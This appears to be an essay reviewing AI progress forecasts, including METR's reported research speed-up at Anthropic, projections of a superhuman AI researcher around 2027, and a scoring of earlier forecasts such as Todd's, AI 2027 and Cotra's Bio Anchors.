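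In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's study that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of such a speed-up by then was less than 4 percent. All the forecasters now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

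Several methods contributed to the new forecast:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Rising effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
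| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least weight. Keeping only the runs that match the new evidence assumes that the equations are right and the true parameter values are unusual. But a result with a probability below 4 percent under the model is also a reason to doubt the equations. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The other methods don't need the full simulation, and most of them still give 2027. However, they rely on much of the same evidence from one company, and METR could not publish most of what it found informative.

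Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings, thinks people are revising their views too quickly. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that growth in experiment compute is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. He also points out that METR studied only AI research. The model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field as more of the same research, whereas many sceptics expect a shortage of data from other fields to delay that step. This is a strong objection to the forecast for all cognitive work, but it doesn't affect the forecast for AI research.

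### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most of the recent forecasts predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
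| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

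Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's median forecast for revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high, but he correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often picked a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale, and didn't fully appreciate that on the lower part of a sigmoid, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

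Todd's forecast for FrontierMath scores followed an S-curve but still rose far too slowly. He expected scores to go from 32 percent at the end of 2026 to 97 percent in 2030, which means the odds of a correct answer would rise about threefold a year. The actual score went from 40 to 94 percent in about nine months, a 23-fold rise in the odds.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and an August update raised this to between 70 and 90 percent. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift (AI's contribution to the pace of progress), which matters most for feedback, was at only 17 percent of the predicted level. By November, Lifland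 and colleagues judged that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. The reversal probably reflects poor measurement of uplift as much as real change.

### Can a track record test the formulas?

A forecast with a sound formula can still fail because of one bad input. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this happened to Cotra's report. Her method and her forecast of spending on compute held up well, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30 percent a year, and it grew by about 200 percent. Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growth of 68 percent a year. She lowered that figure because she thought progress on a narrow test would overstate progress towards transformative AI. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than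 on any other main part of the model.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 years at the actual rate.

The blog also cites John Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, which changed both the growth rates and the threshold. Faster growth alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5 percent of research tasks, which cut the threshold from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP and moved the date to late 2028. The mean across his faster and slower scenarios was 2030. The blog treats this result as a sign that the wrong growth rates explain nearly all of the error, but the result also depends on the lower threshold. The recalculation therefore supports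 the general method but doesn't confirm the brain-based threshold.

An accurate date would not confirm the threshold either, because errors in the threshold and the growth rate can cancel. A threshold twelve orders of magnitude away with 10.7-fold growth gives almost the same date as one 6.5 orders away with 3.6-fold growth. Hans Moravec based two forecasts of human-level AI on the brain's computing power, but in 1988 he predicted it by 2010 and in 1999 by 2040.

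Several of the forecasts that Todd scored were too slow because the trend had steepened in 2024, so they mostly count as one error about growth rates rather than separate failures. They don't show that sigmoids or power laws are the wrong curves.

Predictions about a single link are more informative than final dates. The August model made one about AI's effect on the pace of research, and if METR is right about the cause of the speed-up, that prediction failed within three months. The failure would be evidence against the model's equations or settings for early automation. It would be much weaker evidence about the later stages, in which AI improves its own judgement and then moves beyond AI research, because no system has reached them yet.
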